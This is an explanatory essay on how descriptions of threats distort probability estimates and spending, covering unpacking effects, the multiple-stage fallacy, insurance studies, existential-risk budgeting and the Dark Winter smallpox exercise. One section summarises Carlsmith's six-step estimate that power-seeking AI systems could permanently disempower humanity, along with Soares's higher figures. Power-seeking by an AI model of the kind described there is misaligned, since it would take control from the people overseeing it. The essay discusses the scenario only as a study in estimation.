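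As a remedy, Hill suggests that planners consider how the lost person might have left the search area before dividing it up. But he warns that planners who worry too much about the exits could abandon the right area too early, since searchers often walk past a lost person the first time, and small children may be found only after an almost exhaustive search. One compromise would be for half the team to start with the search area and half with the exits. Hill wants research on how accurate planners' estimates are before anyone adopts these ideas.

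### When a list makes a threat look smaller

More detail can also lower estimates. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that unpacking a category into typical cases made no difference, while unpacking it into atypical ones reduced its judged probability. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, so this contradicts support theory's assumption that unpacking a category can't reduce its support.

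An earlier experiment helps explain why. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 British and American students a set of short problems. One was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, others "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third group "horses or some other types of pets". Across the problems, the average judged probability was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an untypical one such as horses.

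Other students memorised a list of words that included the untypical example before they answered the plain question. Their average was 55.0%, so having horses in mind didn't lower the estimate by itself. The example lowered it only when it was part of the event they were judging. The researchers concluded that people think of a category through its typical members. If a description names an untypical member, people may judge that one instead of the typical ones, even when the description ends with "or some other type".

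The health minister could make the same mistake. If her adviser asks about "a pandemic caused by a virus from thawing permafrost, a parcel sent to the wrong laboratory, or anything else", she may stop thinking about influenza. Her support for "yes" might drop from 20 units to 12, and her estimate from 20% to 13%. An odd scenario can therefore make a real threat look less likely, even if the person presenting it says it is only one example.

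Slovic and colleagues expected the opposite in a case they imagined. An engineer tries to show that burying nuclear waste in a salt bed is safe by going through all the improbable ways it could leak, and his listeners come away thinking, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong." Both outcomes are possible, depending on what people had in mind beforehand. In Sloman and colleagues' account, an untypical example can raise an estimate if it seems more likely than the cases it replaces. It is therefore more likely to raise the estimates of people who had never imagined a leak, and so have few cases to replace, than those of people who already fear influenza.

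Estimates also depend on how varied the examples are. Varied examples generally led to higher estimates than similar ones in four experiments with 1,115 people, reported by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. Participants judged an Italian businessman more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". A list of three influenza strains may therefore suggest a smaller danger than a list of one influenza strain, one coronavirus and one laboratory accident.

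Extra detail can also make an event seem less likely. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which unpacking an event often lowered estimates of its likelihood, especially when people could already bring the details to mind easily. They think the longer description makes the event seem more complicated, which people take as a sign that it is less likely.

Even the rule that the judged probabilities of two opposite possibilities add up to 100% has exceptions. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found cases where they add up to less. For example, some people judged how likely it was that petrol freezes at a higher temperature than alcohol, and others judged the reverse. The two average answers added up to less than 100%, perhaps because most people know almost nothing in favour of either possibility. The same may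 be true of many questions about unprecedented disasters.

### Comparing like with like

A planner who has one estimate for a whole category and a larger total for its parts can't assume that either is right. The single estimate may overlook some ways the event could happen, but adding up separate judgements can give an impossible answer, such as the Tel Aviv total of 164%. When a list is complete, an analyst can scale the figures down so that they add up to 100%. This would lower the farmer's estimated chance of living more than ten years from 69% to 42%. Some search-planning software makes this kind of correction, but Hill points out that it can't undo the effect of unpacking on the original judgements.

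A list of routes to catastrophe has to total 100% only if it also includes an entry for "no catastrophe." Adding that entry would prevent an impossible sum but not the fault-tree problem, because people would still tend to give named routes too much probability and unnamed ones too little.

Redelmeier and colleagues say there is no simple way to eliminate the unpacking effect. They advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity, instead of comparing one named possibility with everything else. They also suggest listing the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis, which may reduce overconfidence in it. They don't explain how to tell when two possibilities are equally specific, which is harder for wars and famines than for diseases with established names. Given Sloman and colleagues' results, a planner's list of threats should also include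 the most typical cases, not just the ones the planner finds interesting.

In the invented country with the fragile food supply, an official who is worried about route B should therefore describe routes A and C in about as much detail as B before estimating how likely any of them is. He should also try to name a few of the routes in the "unnamed" row, and keep that row for those he still can't name.

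## Does multiplying the steps of a scenario give a sound estimate?

The official could list the steps route B requires, give each one a probability, and multiply them, instead of judging the route as a whole. This seems the obvious way to guard against a persuasive story, because a weak step has to appear as a low probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends this approach for AI, advising analysts to split a complicated scenario into parts small enough to question one at a time instead of putting a single probability on all of it.

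For a scenario with n steps, the multiplication used for the invasion of Poland becomes

$$P(S_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } S_n) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times \dots \times P(S_n \mid S_1, \dots, S_{n-1})$$

The probability of each step after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps. The multiplication rule is a theorem, but people disagree about which probabilities to use and which steps to include.

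### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021) used the method to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

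| Step, if all earlier steps have happened | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
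| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and asks readers to treat it as tentative. When he used low values for every step he got about 1%, and with high values about 40%. In a note from May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. Small increases in several steps are enough to double the product. For example, it doubles if the first five steps are raised to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, none of which is more than 12 points above the original value.

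The 5% is the probability of one fairly detailed scenario. Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two for cases where AI systems seize power without all six steps, for example because scientists build them out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people or does fatal harm without seeking power. The product can therefore only be a lower bound on the probability of the broad category of AI catastrophe.

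### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate probabilities this way. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplied together, those chances come to less than 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

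The entry acknowledges that Trump's success doesn't prove 2% was a bad forecast in August, since unlikely things sometimes happen. It objects to the estimates for the last two stages. A candidate who has survived four rounds that were expected to give him trouble is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the fifth should be well above 50%.

The blogger Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's full explanation of how multiplying steps can go wrong. Yudkowsky says people often use the probability a step has today when they need the probability it would have if the earlier steps had happened. He adds that even those who know this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.

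Multiplying the steps as if they were independent can produce a large error. Suppose a disaster needs six steps, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has a 90% chance of following the last in a careless world and a 50% chance in a careful one. If we don't know which world we are in, each step considered on its own has a 70% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 12%. But the chance of all six steps is 53% in the careless world and about 2% in the careful one, so the correct estimate is the average, about 27%. An analyst who estimated each step given the earlier ones would start at 70% and reach 88% by the last, because each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless.

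Yudkowsky's next complaint applies even when the steps have no common cause. People tend to choose middling probabilities, and those who have read about overconfidence may be especially reluctant to write 95%. A value of 70% sounds modest, but it has a drastic effect in a long chain:

| Value given to every step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 1.4% |
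| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

If the correct probability for each of six steps is 90%, the whole scenario is slightly more likely than not. An analyst who cautiously puts each step at 70% will estimate its chance at about one in eight. Someone who wants a low number can get one by splitting the scenario into more steps.

People also forget that an outcome may happen in other ways, so some of the steps they multiply aren't necessary. Yudkowsky says of the whole practice, "It's a doomed methodology." This is compatible with his advice in *Burdensome Details* to question each detail separately, because a reader can find out that nobody has a reason for a detail without assigning it a numerical probability.

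### Soares's numbers

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same objection to Carlsmith's report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each step will tend towards a probability of 50% for each. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.5%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

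Carlsmith's appendix gives some evidence that the number of steps doesn't determine the answer. There he compresses his six steps into three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. If the number of steps did determine the answer, halving it should have raised the product. But Carlsmith already knew his first result, and he admits that he had grown used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement is only weak evidence.

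Soares also tried the exercise. He gave the three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of catastrophe. He gave the six steps 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He takes the drop as a sign that he commits the fallacy too. The eight-point drop is real but small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%.

Most of that gap comes from the two men's different beliefs about AI. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figure for whether the systems will exist by 2070, his three-step answer would rise only from 4.6% to 6.0%. They disagree far more about whether safe systems are much harder to build (35% for Carlsmith, 95% for Soares) and whether unsafe ones would then disempower humanity (20% for Carlsmith, 95% for Soares). The totals alone would not show where they disagree, so writing down the steps is useful even to someone who distrusts the product.

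### Why people also overrate long chains

So far it looks as if listing steps makes disasters seem too unlikely. But an older line of research found that people rate chains of events too highly. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets. The three kinds of bet involved drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back:

| To win, draw a red marble | Share of red in the bag | Chance of winning |
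|---|---|---|
| Seven times in a row | 90% | 48% |
| Once, in a single try | 50% | 50% |
| At least once in seven tries | 10% | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven successes in a row to betting on a single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one success in seven tries. Each time they picked the bet they were less likely to win, though only by about two percentage points. In both cases, they judged the probability of the combined event to be closer to the probability of each draw in it than it was.

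Tversky and Kahneman explained this by anchoring. People start from the 90% or 10% chance of a single draw and don't adjust far enough, like the forecaster who starts from 20% for Poland. They pointed out that both errors can lead to false comfort. People overestimate the chance that a product launch will succeed, because every step has to work, and underestimate the chance that a nuclear reactor will fail, because it can fail if any one essential component does. A detailed disaster scenario also needs every step to happen, so people who judge it by feel will tend to find it too likely.

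Familiarity with the separate events doesn't seem to stop people from overestimating the probability that all of them will happen. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that people with more experience of the separate events gave estimates that tracked the true probabilities better but were still too high. Memory aids that reminded people of the separate probabilities reduced the overestimation. In one model the researchers tested, people take a kind of weighted average of the separate probabilities instead of multiplying them. For six steps at 90% each, the simple average is 90% and the product is 53%.

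Both findings can be right, because they are about different tasks. Bar-Hillel's bettors could see the chance of each draw but misjudged the chance of the whole sequence. Someone who commits the multiple-stage fallacy multiplies correctly but starts with step values that are too low. If a scenario has six steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, its probability is about 53%, but the same analyst might estimate 75% by intuition and 12% by multiplying their own step values.

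Unlike the bettors, who were told how many marbles were red, planners have to estimate the probabilities themselves. In the experiments reported in *Naive probability* (2015), people estimated the chances of one-off events, and their figures for single events, for combinations and for one event given another were inconsistent. Multiplying the steps of a scenario relies on the last kind of figure. Some contradictions are easy to catch. If a planner gives the first step a 60% chance, and the second an 80% chance once the first has happened, his figures imply a chance of at least 48% for the second step overall. If he had earlier put that chance at one in three, he would have to revise at least one of the three figures.

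### Is splitting the scenario the real problem?

Carlsmith had raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his report, and he replied to Soares that some claims do require many separate things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who refused to break that claim into steps would miss how improbable it is. He made the same point in an Effective Altruism Forum exchange about *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, saying that giving up decomposition altogether can hide how much a claim requires.

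Carlsmith thinks an argument should be split where its uncertainties are really separate. When one underlying factor drives several steps, that factor should be a step of its own. In the example of the careless and careful worlds, this means making the type of world the first step, multiplying the six steps for each world, and averaging the two results, which gives the correct 27%. He doubts that his own argument has padding. It needs AI to arrive, safety to be a hard problem, and people to fail at it, and he thinks reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons.

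This defends the method better than it defends the 5% estimate. Carlsmith concedes that he would like to know more about what might link his steps, such as general incompetence in how societies respond to danger. If such a link is strong, his probabilities for the later steps are too low unless he has already allowed for it. But he also lists reasons the estimate may be too high. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he discusses it mostly with people who were already worried.

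Kaufman defends the method from experience. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, would work. Kaufman replies that he did make each step conditional on the earlier ones. He had also decided in advance how high the probability must be for him to sign up, and he wanted it to come out high. In his first attempt, he included so many "other" entries that they gave a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons. This is the opposite of the fault-tree result, where "other" got too little probability.

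Kaufman adds that businesses routinely multiply steps to predict what share of people will become customers, and that this works much better than guessing the total. This is a fair point, but a business can count how many people get through each step, which nobody can do for the fall of civilisations. He asks readers for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. The argument needs them, because a failed forecast about Trump and a disputed one about cryonics are little evidence of whether it works.

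### Checking the product

The easiest check is a direct estimate of the whole scenario, which the planner should write down before listing any steps. An estimate made afterwards comes too late to serve as a check, as Carlsmith's appendix shows. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) advises AI forecasting systems to work through chains of conditional probabilities explicitly but to treat the result as one more piece of evidence, because "a guess run through a formula is still a guess." The direct estimate is also a guess, and Bar-Hillel's results suggest that it may be too high. If it is 20% and the product is 2%, the planner should look for the steps that lower the product most rather than just average the two figures. For each of those steps, he should ask how likely it would seem if he had actually watched the earlier ones happen.

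Another way to check the estimate is to merge steps. Carlsmith's second and third steps multiply to 32%, and the single step that roughly replaces them in his appendix has a probability of 35%. His last three steps multiply to 25%, and their replacement has a probability of 20%. Differences this small are reassuring, within the limits already mentioned. If merging two steps doubled their combined probability, the error would probably be in the longer list.

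To find alternative routes to disaster, the planner can ask of each step whether the disaster could still happen without it. Soares proposes a more demanding exercise, breaking survival into steps too. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Multiplying made-up probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith asks how the world avoids catastrophe when he should ask how it reaches a state where catastrophe is very unlikely.

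Carlsmith answers that people might survive without all three of Soares's conditions. He is right, and requiring all three repeats the mistake of treating optional steps as necessary. The exercise is still worth doing. If catastrophe by the six steps has a 5% chance and survival by the three conditions has a 22.5% chance, neither scenario covers the remaining 72.5%, and the planner has to decide how to divide it between catastrophe and survival.

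*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a long list of alternative routes can inflate a probability estimate, just as a long list of steps can deflate it. Six independent routes at 10% each give a 47% chance that at least one occurs, but at 2% each the chance is 11%. Someone who dislikes extreme numbers may feel that 10% is already a low estimate for an obscure route. The official who adds new routes should be as willing to write 0.1% for one of them as 95% for a step that the earlier steps have made almost certain.

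## Does the description of a threat change what people will pay to prevent it?

An official who has put a sensible probability on every route to catastrophe still has to decide how much to spend on each. The wording of a threat seems to affect that decision too, and much of the evidence comes from questions about insurance.

In *Rediscovering Risk*, Johnson (2004) recalls a 1993 study he published with three colleagues that asked people what they would pay for various insurance policies. Yudkowsky describes another part of the study, in which three groups of MBA students due to travel to Bangkok priced terrorism insurance for all or part of the trip.

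| Policy | Average payment offered |
|---|---|
| **$100,000 of life insurance for a flight to London** | |
| Death from terrorism | $14.12 |
| Death from any cause | $12.13 |
| **Hospital insurance** | |
| Stays caused by disease | $89.10 |
| Stays caused by accidents | $69.55 |
| Stays for any reason | $41.53 |
| **Terrorism insurance for a trip to Bangkok** | |
| Flight home | $17.19 |
| Flights in both directions | $13.90 |
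| Whole trip | $7.44 |

In each set, the last policy covers everything the others do and more, yet people offered the least for it. The London result is even more surprising because cover for any cause of death also saves a family from having to prove that a crash was terrorism. The Bangkok policies all named terrorism and differed only in how much of the journey they covered. Perhaps the students found a bomb on a plane easier to picture than an attack at an unspecified point in the trip.

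Johnson gives only averages, which a few high offers can raise, so the $2 gap for the London flight is weaker evidence than the hospital figures. For hospital cover, people offered more than twice as much for a policy against disease alone as for one against everything. People may also have taken the questions as hints, since a student asked about the flight home may suspect that something is wrong with that flight. Medical students who recommended more brain scans after reading a longer list of diseases may have taken the list as a similar hint.

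### Noticing, judging and weighting

Craig Fox, a psychologist then at Duke University, wrote about these effects in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argues that a threat's influence on a decision depends on whether people notice it, how likely they judge it to be, and how much weight they give that likelihood.

People never notice most dangers. Fox puts the average American's yearly chance of choking to death on food at about 1 in 160,000, yet hardly anybody thinks about it or spends money to prevent it. By contrast, the word "terrorism" appeared in 19 *New York Times* headlines in the six months before the attacks and in 246 in the six months after. Like a headline, an insurance policy that names terrorism draws people's attention to the danger.

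Once people have noticed a threat, unpacking it can make it seem more likely. Fox also cites the 1993 study's finding that people offered more for hospital cover against "any disease or accident" than for cover "for any reason". The second policy covers everything in the first, as well as childbirth, but the words "any reason" don't remind people of cancer or a car crash. Added detail can have the same effect, as it did with the invasion of Poland. Fox gives the example of a passenger whose neighbour resembles one of the hijackers, and who then imagines a ceramic knife hidden in the man's bag.

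According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, people give small probabilities too much weight and larger ones too little. Raising a risk from zero to 1% therefore frightens them more than raising it from 1% to 2%. Strong feelings seem to exaggerate this effect. In an experiment that Fox describes, people found an electric shock about as unattractive as losing $20, but would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money.

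Probability weighting can explain why people would pay more in total to prevent each part of a threat separately than to prevent the whole. Suppose people treat a 1% risk as if it were 5%, and a 2% risk as if it were 7%. Two 1% risks then count for 10% when considered separately, but only 7% when combined. Weighting can't explain why people would pay more for one part than for the whole, because the more likely event still gets more weight. If people pay more for insurance against disease than for insurance that covers any reason, they must either judge disease more likely than all reasons combined or be influenced by something other than probability.

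Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, favour dread as the explanation when a risk is frightening. They argue that a terrible outcome can take up so much of people's attention that they hardly consider its probability, and that prospect theory gives no reason to expect the weight people give a probability to change dramatically with the risk's description. The London figures are consistent with this. Paying $14.12 for $100,000 of cover would be fair if terrorists destroyed about one flight in 7,100. Fox says that well over 20,000 domestic flights leave American airports every day, so at that rate terrorists would destroy nearly three a day. People do pay more than the fair price for insurance, but it is hard to believe that anyone worked out this price from a probability. Dread is a less natural explanation for the hospital figures, since "disease"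 is not much more frightening than "any reason".

One study comes close to isolating errors in judged likelihood. In 1996 Fox, Rogers and Tversky asked professional options traders to set selling prices for various gambles. When the traders knew the odds, they priced a gamble at its expected value, the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, so they gave small probabilities no extra weight. When the prize depended on the future closing price of familiar shares, their prices for specific events added up to more than their price for the broader event those events made up. Fox's explanation is that the traders still calculated expected values, but from subadditive probabilities. The traders were selling chances of a gain, not buying protection, so the result may not apply exactly to spending on prevention. But it suggests that telling officials to multiply each loss by its probability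 won't help much if the description of the threat has already inflated their estimate of that probability.

### The appeal of zero

People particularly like eliminating a risk. Johnson suspects that car insurance valid only on odd-numbered days would sell for much less than half the price of ordinary cover. But whether a measure eliminates a risk depends on how someone defines the risk. Fox gives the example of a skier who learns that a weekend's skiing carries about a 1 in 23,000 chance of death. Staying at home eliminates that risk, but it is equally accurate to say that it reduces the skier's total chance of accidental death that year from 345 to 301 in a million, which sounds like a poor reason to give up a holiday.

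Kahneman and Tversky found the same thing with money. Most people preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The researchers then described a two-stage game in which players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage and had to choose in advance between a certain $30 there and an 80% chance of $45. The overall chances were the same as before, since 80% of 25% is 20%, but now most people chose the $30, which seems certain if one ignores the first stage.

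In the invented country, closing route A would eliminate a 0.4% risk and cut the total risk of a food collapse from 2.0% to 1.6%. A measure that made every route a quarter less likely would cut the total to 1.5%. The broader measure is better at the same price, but it doesn't eliminate any route, and an official who looks only at route A may never compare the two. Fox similarly worries that the public may demand every available resource to bring airline hijackings close to zero while mechanical failure and mid-air collisions remain as likely as before.

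### When people spend their own money

The insurance questions were hypothetical, but *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment in which the losses involved large sums of real money. Many people would pay nothing to insure against very unlikely losses, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. An average of $14 could therefore come from many people who would pay nothing and a few who would pay $100. When people didn't know the exact probability, fewer of them refused to pay and the rest offered more. However, the experiment varied how precisely people knew the odds, not how specifically the threat was described.

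Fox describes one occasion when a specific prediction did lead people to buy insurance. The New Madrid fault in Missouri had not produced a major earthquake since 1812, and he thinks local people probably gave the possibility little thought. In November 1989, a Memphis newspaper reported that Iben Browning, a climatologist who sold long-range weather forecasts to businesses, expected an earthquake there on or around December 3, 1990. Although the article also quoted earthquake experts who rejected the forecast, insurance sales rose steeply and many people made plans to leave the area.

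No major earthquake came. The forecast had no basis, but it drew attention to a real fault, and earthquake insurance pays out whenever an earthquake happens. People who bought insurance because of the flawed scenario were therefore protected against the broad category of earthquakes, while those who planned to leave for a few days in December were protecting themselves only against the scenario. The predicted date may not explain all the sales, since a serious earthquake had struck San Francisco only weeks before the article appeared.

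Insurers have been inconsistent about named and unnamed threats too. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, explain that American property insurance once covered only the causes of loss named in the policy. From the 1930s insurers moved to "all perils" policies, which cover every cause not specifically excluded. Before September 2001 these policies generally covered terrorism at almost no extra charge. Afterwards insurers excluded it and sold terrorism coverage separately at a high price, if at all.

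Kunreuther and Pauly describe how an insurer could have priced the older policies sensibly:

$$P = p_K + p_U$$

Here p_K is the probability of paying for a known cause and p_U is the probability of paying for one that nobody has identified. This is the sum rule again, with the known causes grouped together. Past losses from unlisted causes provide an estimate of p_U. They know of no evidence that insurers did this. They suggest that insurers ignored any event whose probability seemed below some threshold, and so treated a very small chance of ruin as zero.

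Terrorism cover became more expensive partly because the September 11 attacks cost insurers close to $40 billion, which was a good reason to revise an estimate, and not only because terrorism was now named as a separate risk. Insurers had already had some warning. A bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993 killed six people and caused $725 million of insured damage, yet American insurers went on covering terrorism for almost nothing. In Northern Ireland and South Africa, insurers had stopped covering it in the 1970s after attacks there. The low American price, set when terrorism was an unexamined part of a broader category, was no better founded than the panic after 2001.

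Kunreuther and Pauly say that people value all-perils homeowners' policies because they know they are covered for everything except the named exclusions, and will pay considerably more for that certainty than for protection against a list of perils. In the hypothetical questions, by contrast, people offered less for the broader cover. One possible reason for the difference is that a homeowner can compare the two kinds of policy and see what the narrower one leaves out. All-perils cover accounted for 93% of homeowners' policies by 1995, but mortgage lenders also wanted it as a condition of a loan, so that share doesn't reflect only homeowners' preferences.

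### Splitting a line in the budget

When a planner divides a fixed budget among threats, the number of threats listed can matter as much as their wording. Judged probabilities and budget shares tend to follow the number of categories on the list, an effect called partition dependence. For probabilities, Fox's explanation is that people start by dividing the odds equally among the possibilities they have in mind, then adjust too little. A passenger who thinks "my plane will be hijacked or it won't" starts from one in two, while one who asks which of the day's domestic flights would be hijacked, if one were, starts from one in 20,000. These are different questions, but a nervous passenger may confuse them.

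A simple formula shows what the same habit would do to a budget. Suppose a threat takes up k of the n lines on a list and deserves a share m of the money. If the planner gives an equal division a weight of w, the threat receives

$$\text{share} = w\,\frac{k}{n} + (1-w)\,m$$

Suppose a minister has $100 million to divide among pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid strikes. Pandemics deserve 30% of it, but she gives each budget line the average of what it deserves and an equal share. With three lines, pandemics get about $32 million. If an adviser splits pandemics into natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, they fill three of five lines and get $45 million. The extra $13 million comes from nuclear war and asteroids, although nobody has learned anything new about the threats.

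Spreading money across projects is often reasonable, particularly when the planner doesn't know which will work. But that doesn't justify giving pandemics more money because they take up three lines on a list instead of one. The minister could check for this effect by dividing the money among the three broad threats, then dividing it again using the longer list. If the total for pandemics changes, the way the threats are listed has affected the decision.

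### When survival means escaping every risk

Even with a fixed list and exact probabilities, people divide money badly among risks that could each end humanity. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, start from the fact that surviving one such risk is little use if another kills everyone. For independent risks, the quantity to maximise is therefore a product:

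$$S = \prod_i (s_i + a_i v_i)$$

For each risk, s is the chance of surviving it with no extra spending, v is the money spent on it, and a is how much each unit of money raises the chance of survival.

This changes which improvements are worth most. If the chance of surviving one risk is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%, raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 9% × 40%, or 3.6%. Raising the second to 80% gives 4% × 80%, or 3.2%. The first improvement is better because it is proportionally larger, more than doubling the chance of surviving that risk, while the second exactly doubles it.

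The best rule uses the ratio s/a, which Elga and colleagues call "complacency". Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending on a risk raises its ratio, so once it has caught up with the next lowest, the planner should divide further money to keep the two level, and so on until the budget runs out. Here is an invented example with $100 million to spend:

| Risk | Chance of surviving it now | Gain if it got the whole budget | Ratio s/a | Best spending | Chance afterwards |
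|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 40 points | $50m | $87.5m | 55% |
| Y | 50% | 40 points | $125m | $12.5m | 55% |
| Z | 80% | 10 points | $800m | $0 | 80% |

The spending brings X and Y to the same ratio, $137.5 million, and Z never qualifies for funding. The chance of surviving all three rises from 8% to 24.2%, compared with 17.6% under an equal split.

Elga and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 2,072 Americans recruited online. Each participant played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three dangers. In the first experiment, 783 people saw how much the money would reduce the probability of each disaster. They correctly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model fitted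 to their choices, their response to the ease of reducing a risk was about 80% as strong as it should have been, and their response to the chance of surviving it was only about 25% as strong as it should have been.

The finding about evenness rests partly on average allocations, which can mislead. If half the participants put everything on X and the other half put everything on Y, the average would be an even split that nobody chose. Averaging less easily explains the weak response to survival chances.

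Wording the same problems differently didn't noticeably improve people's performance. Another 797 people saw the problems in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster, and 492 more also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. Although this factor contains the information a planner needs to rank the risks, it seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a test question, compared with about a third in the other versions.

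These results apply less to the actual threats on a government's list than the 4% and 40% example suggests. When the chances of surviving two risks are 99% and 99.9%, the difference changes the ratio s/a by less than 1%. The rule is then roughly to buy the largest reduction in probability per dollar, which people are better at. People's preference for even splits could still waste money, but less than in the experiment, where each extra dollar did as much good as the last. Real projects usually have diminishing returns, which makes spreading money more sensible. Elga and colleagues acknowledge this, and they want the work repeated with policymakers, since members of the public dividing imaginary money may not behave like people who control a real budget.

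Elga and colleagues also suggest that an adviser could show a minister several complete budgets, each labelled with the overall chance of catastrophe, instead of describing each project separately. In the invented example, the minister would see 82.4% for the equal split and 75.8% for the best one, and could choose correctly without knowing the rule. They haven't tested this, and it would leave the adviser to decide which risks to include in the overall figure.

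## What happened when governments prepared for particular scenarios?

Governments divide money and staff among threats, and official reviews record how some of their choices turned out. A government can prepare for the wrong scenario, prepare for too few scenarios, or choose a good scenario and then fail to act on what it learns. These faults need different remedies. For example, a longer list of scenarios won't help a government that ignores the ones it already has.

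### Smallpox and Dark Winter

On June 22 and 23, 2001, a group of former senior American officials acted out a smallpox attack at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Smallpox is a contagious and often fatal disease that nobody had caught naturally since the 1970s. According to *Dark Winter*, the Center for Health Security's page about the exercise, the officials played members of the National Security Council in three mock meetings covering 14 days of the scenario. By day 13, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), a release of the virus in three shopping malls had led to about 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths. The country was running out of vaccine, and federal and state officials disagreed about how to contain the disease. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) adds that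 the disease had spread to 25 states and 15 other countries.

The script of *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) shows that the players followed events through briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips. Lakoff explains in *Unprepared* that nobody had ever carried out an attack like the one in the exercise, and its likelihood was almost impossible to assess, so people who worried about biological weapons needed another way to convince officials that the threat was serious. The format suited that aim because imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Students who merely pictured a Carter victory came to think it more probable, and the *Dark Winter* players spent two days acting out their scenario.

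Critics focused on the scenario's assumptions. Duffy, writing for *Backwoods Home* magazine, reports that each infected person infected ten others and that only 20% of Americans were immune. He calls the second figure debatable because 42% of the population had never had the vaccine and most of the rest had received it about 30 years earlier. Fox News' *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated* says that the imaginary epidemic reached three million cases and one million deaths within two months, and objects that such a result is only as good as the rules that produced it.

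The outcome depends heavily on the assumed rate of spread. At ten new infections per case, 3,000 infections become three million in three rounds. A later smallpox exercise for transatlantic leaders assumed three new infections per case in the first round and 0.25 in the second, after vaccination and other measures had begun to work (Center for Health Security, 2022). At those rates, 3,000 infections lead to 9,000 more and then to 2,250, so the epidemic is shrinking by the second round. Much of the difference arises because vaccine ran short in Dark Winter, but even the first-round rates differ by a factor of more than three.

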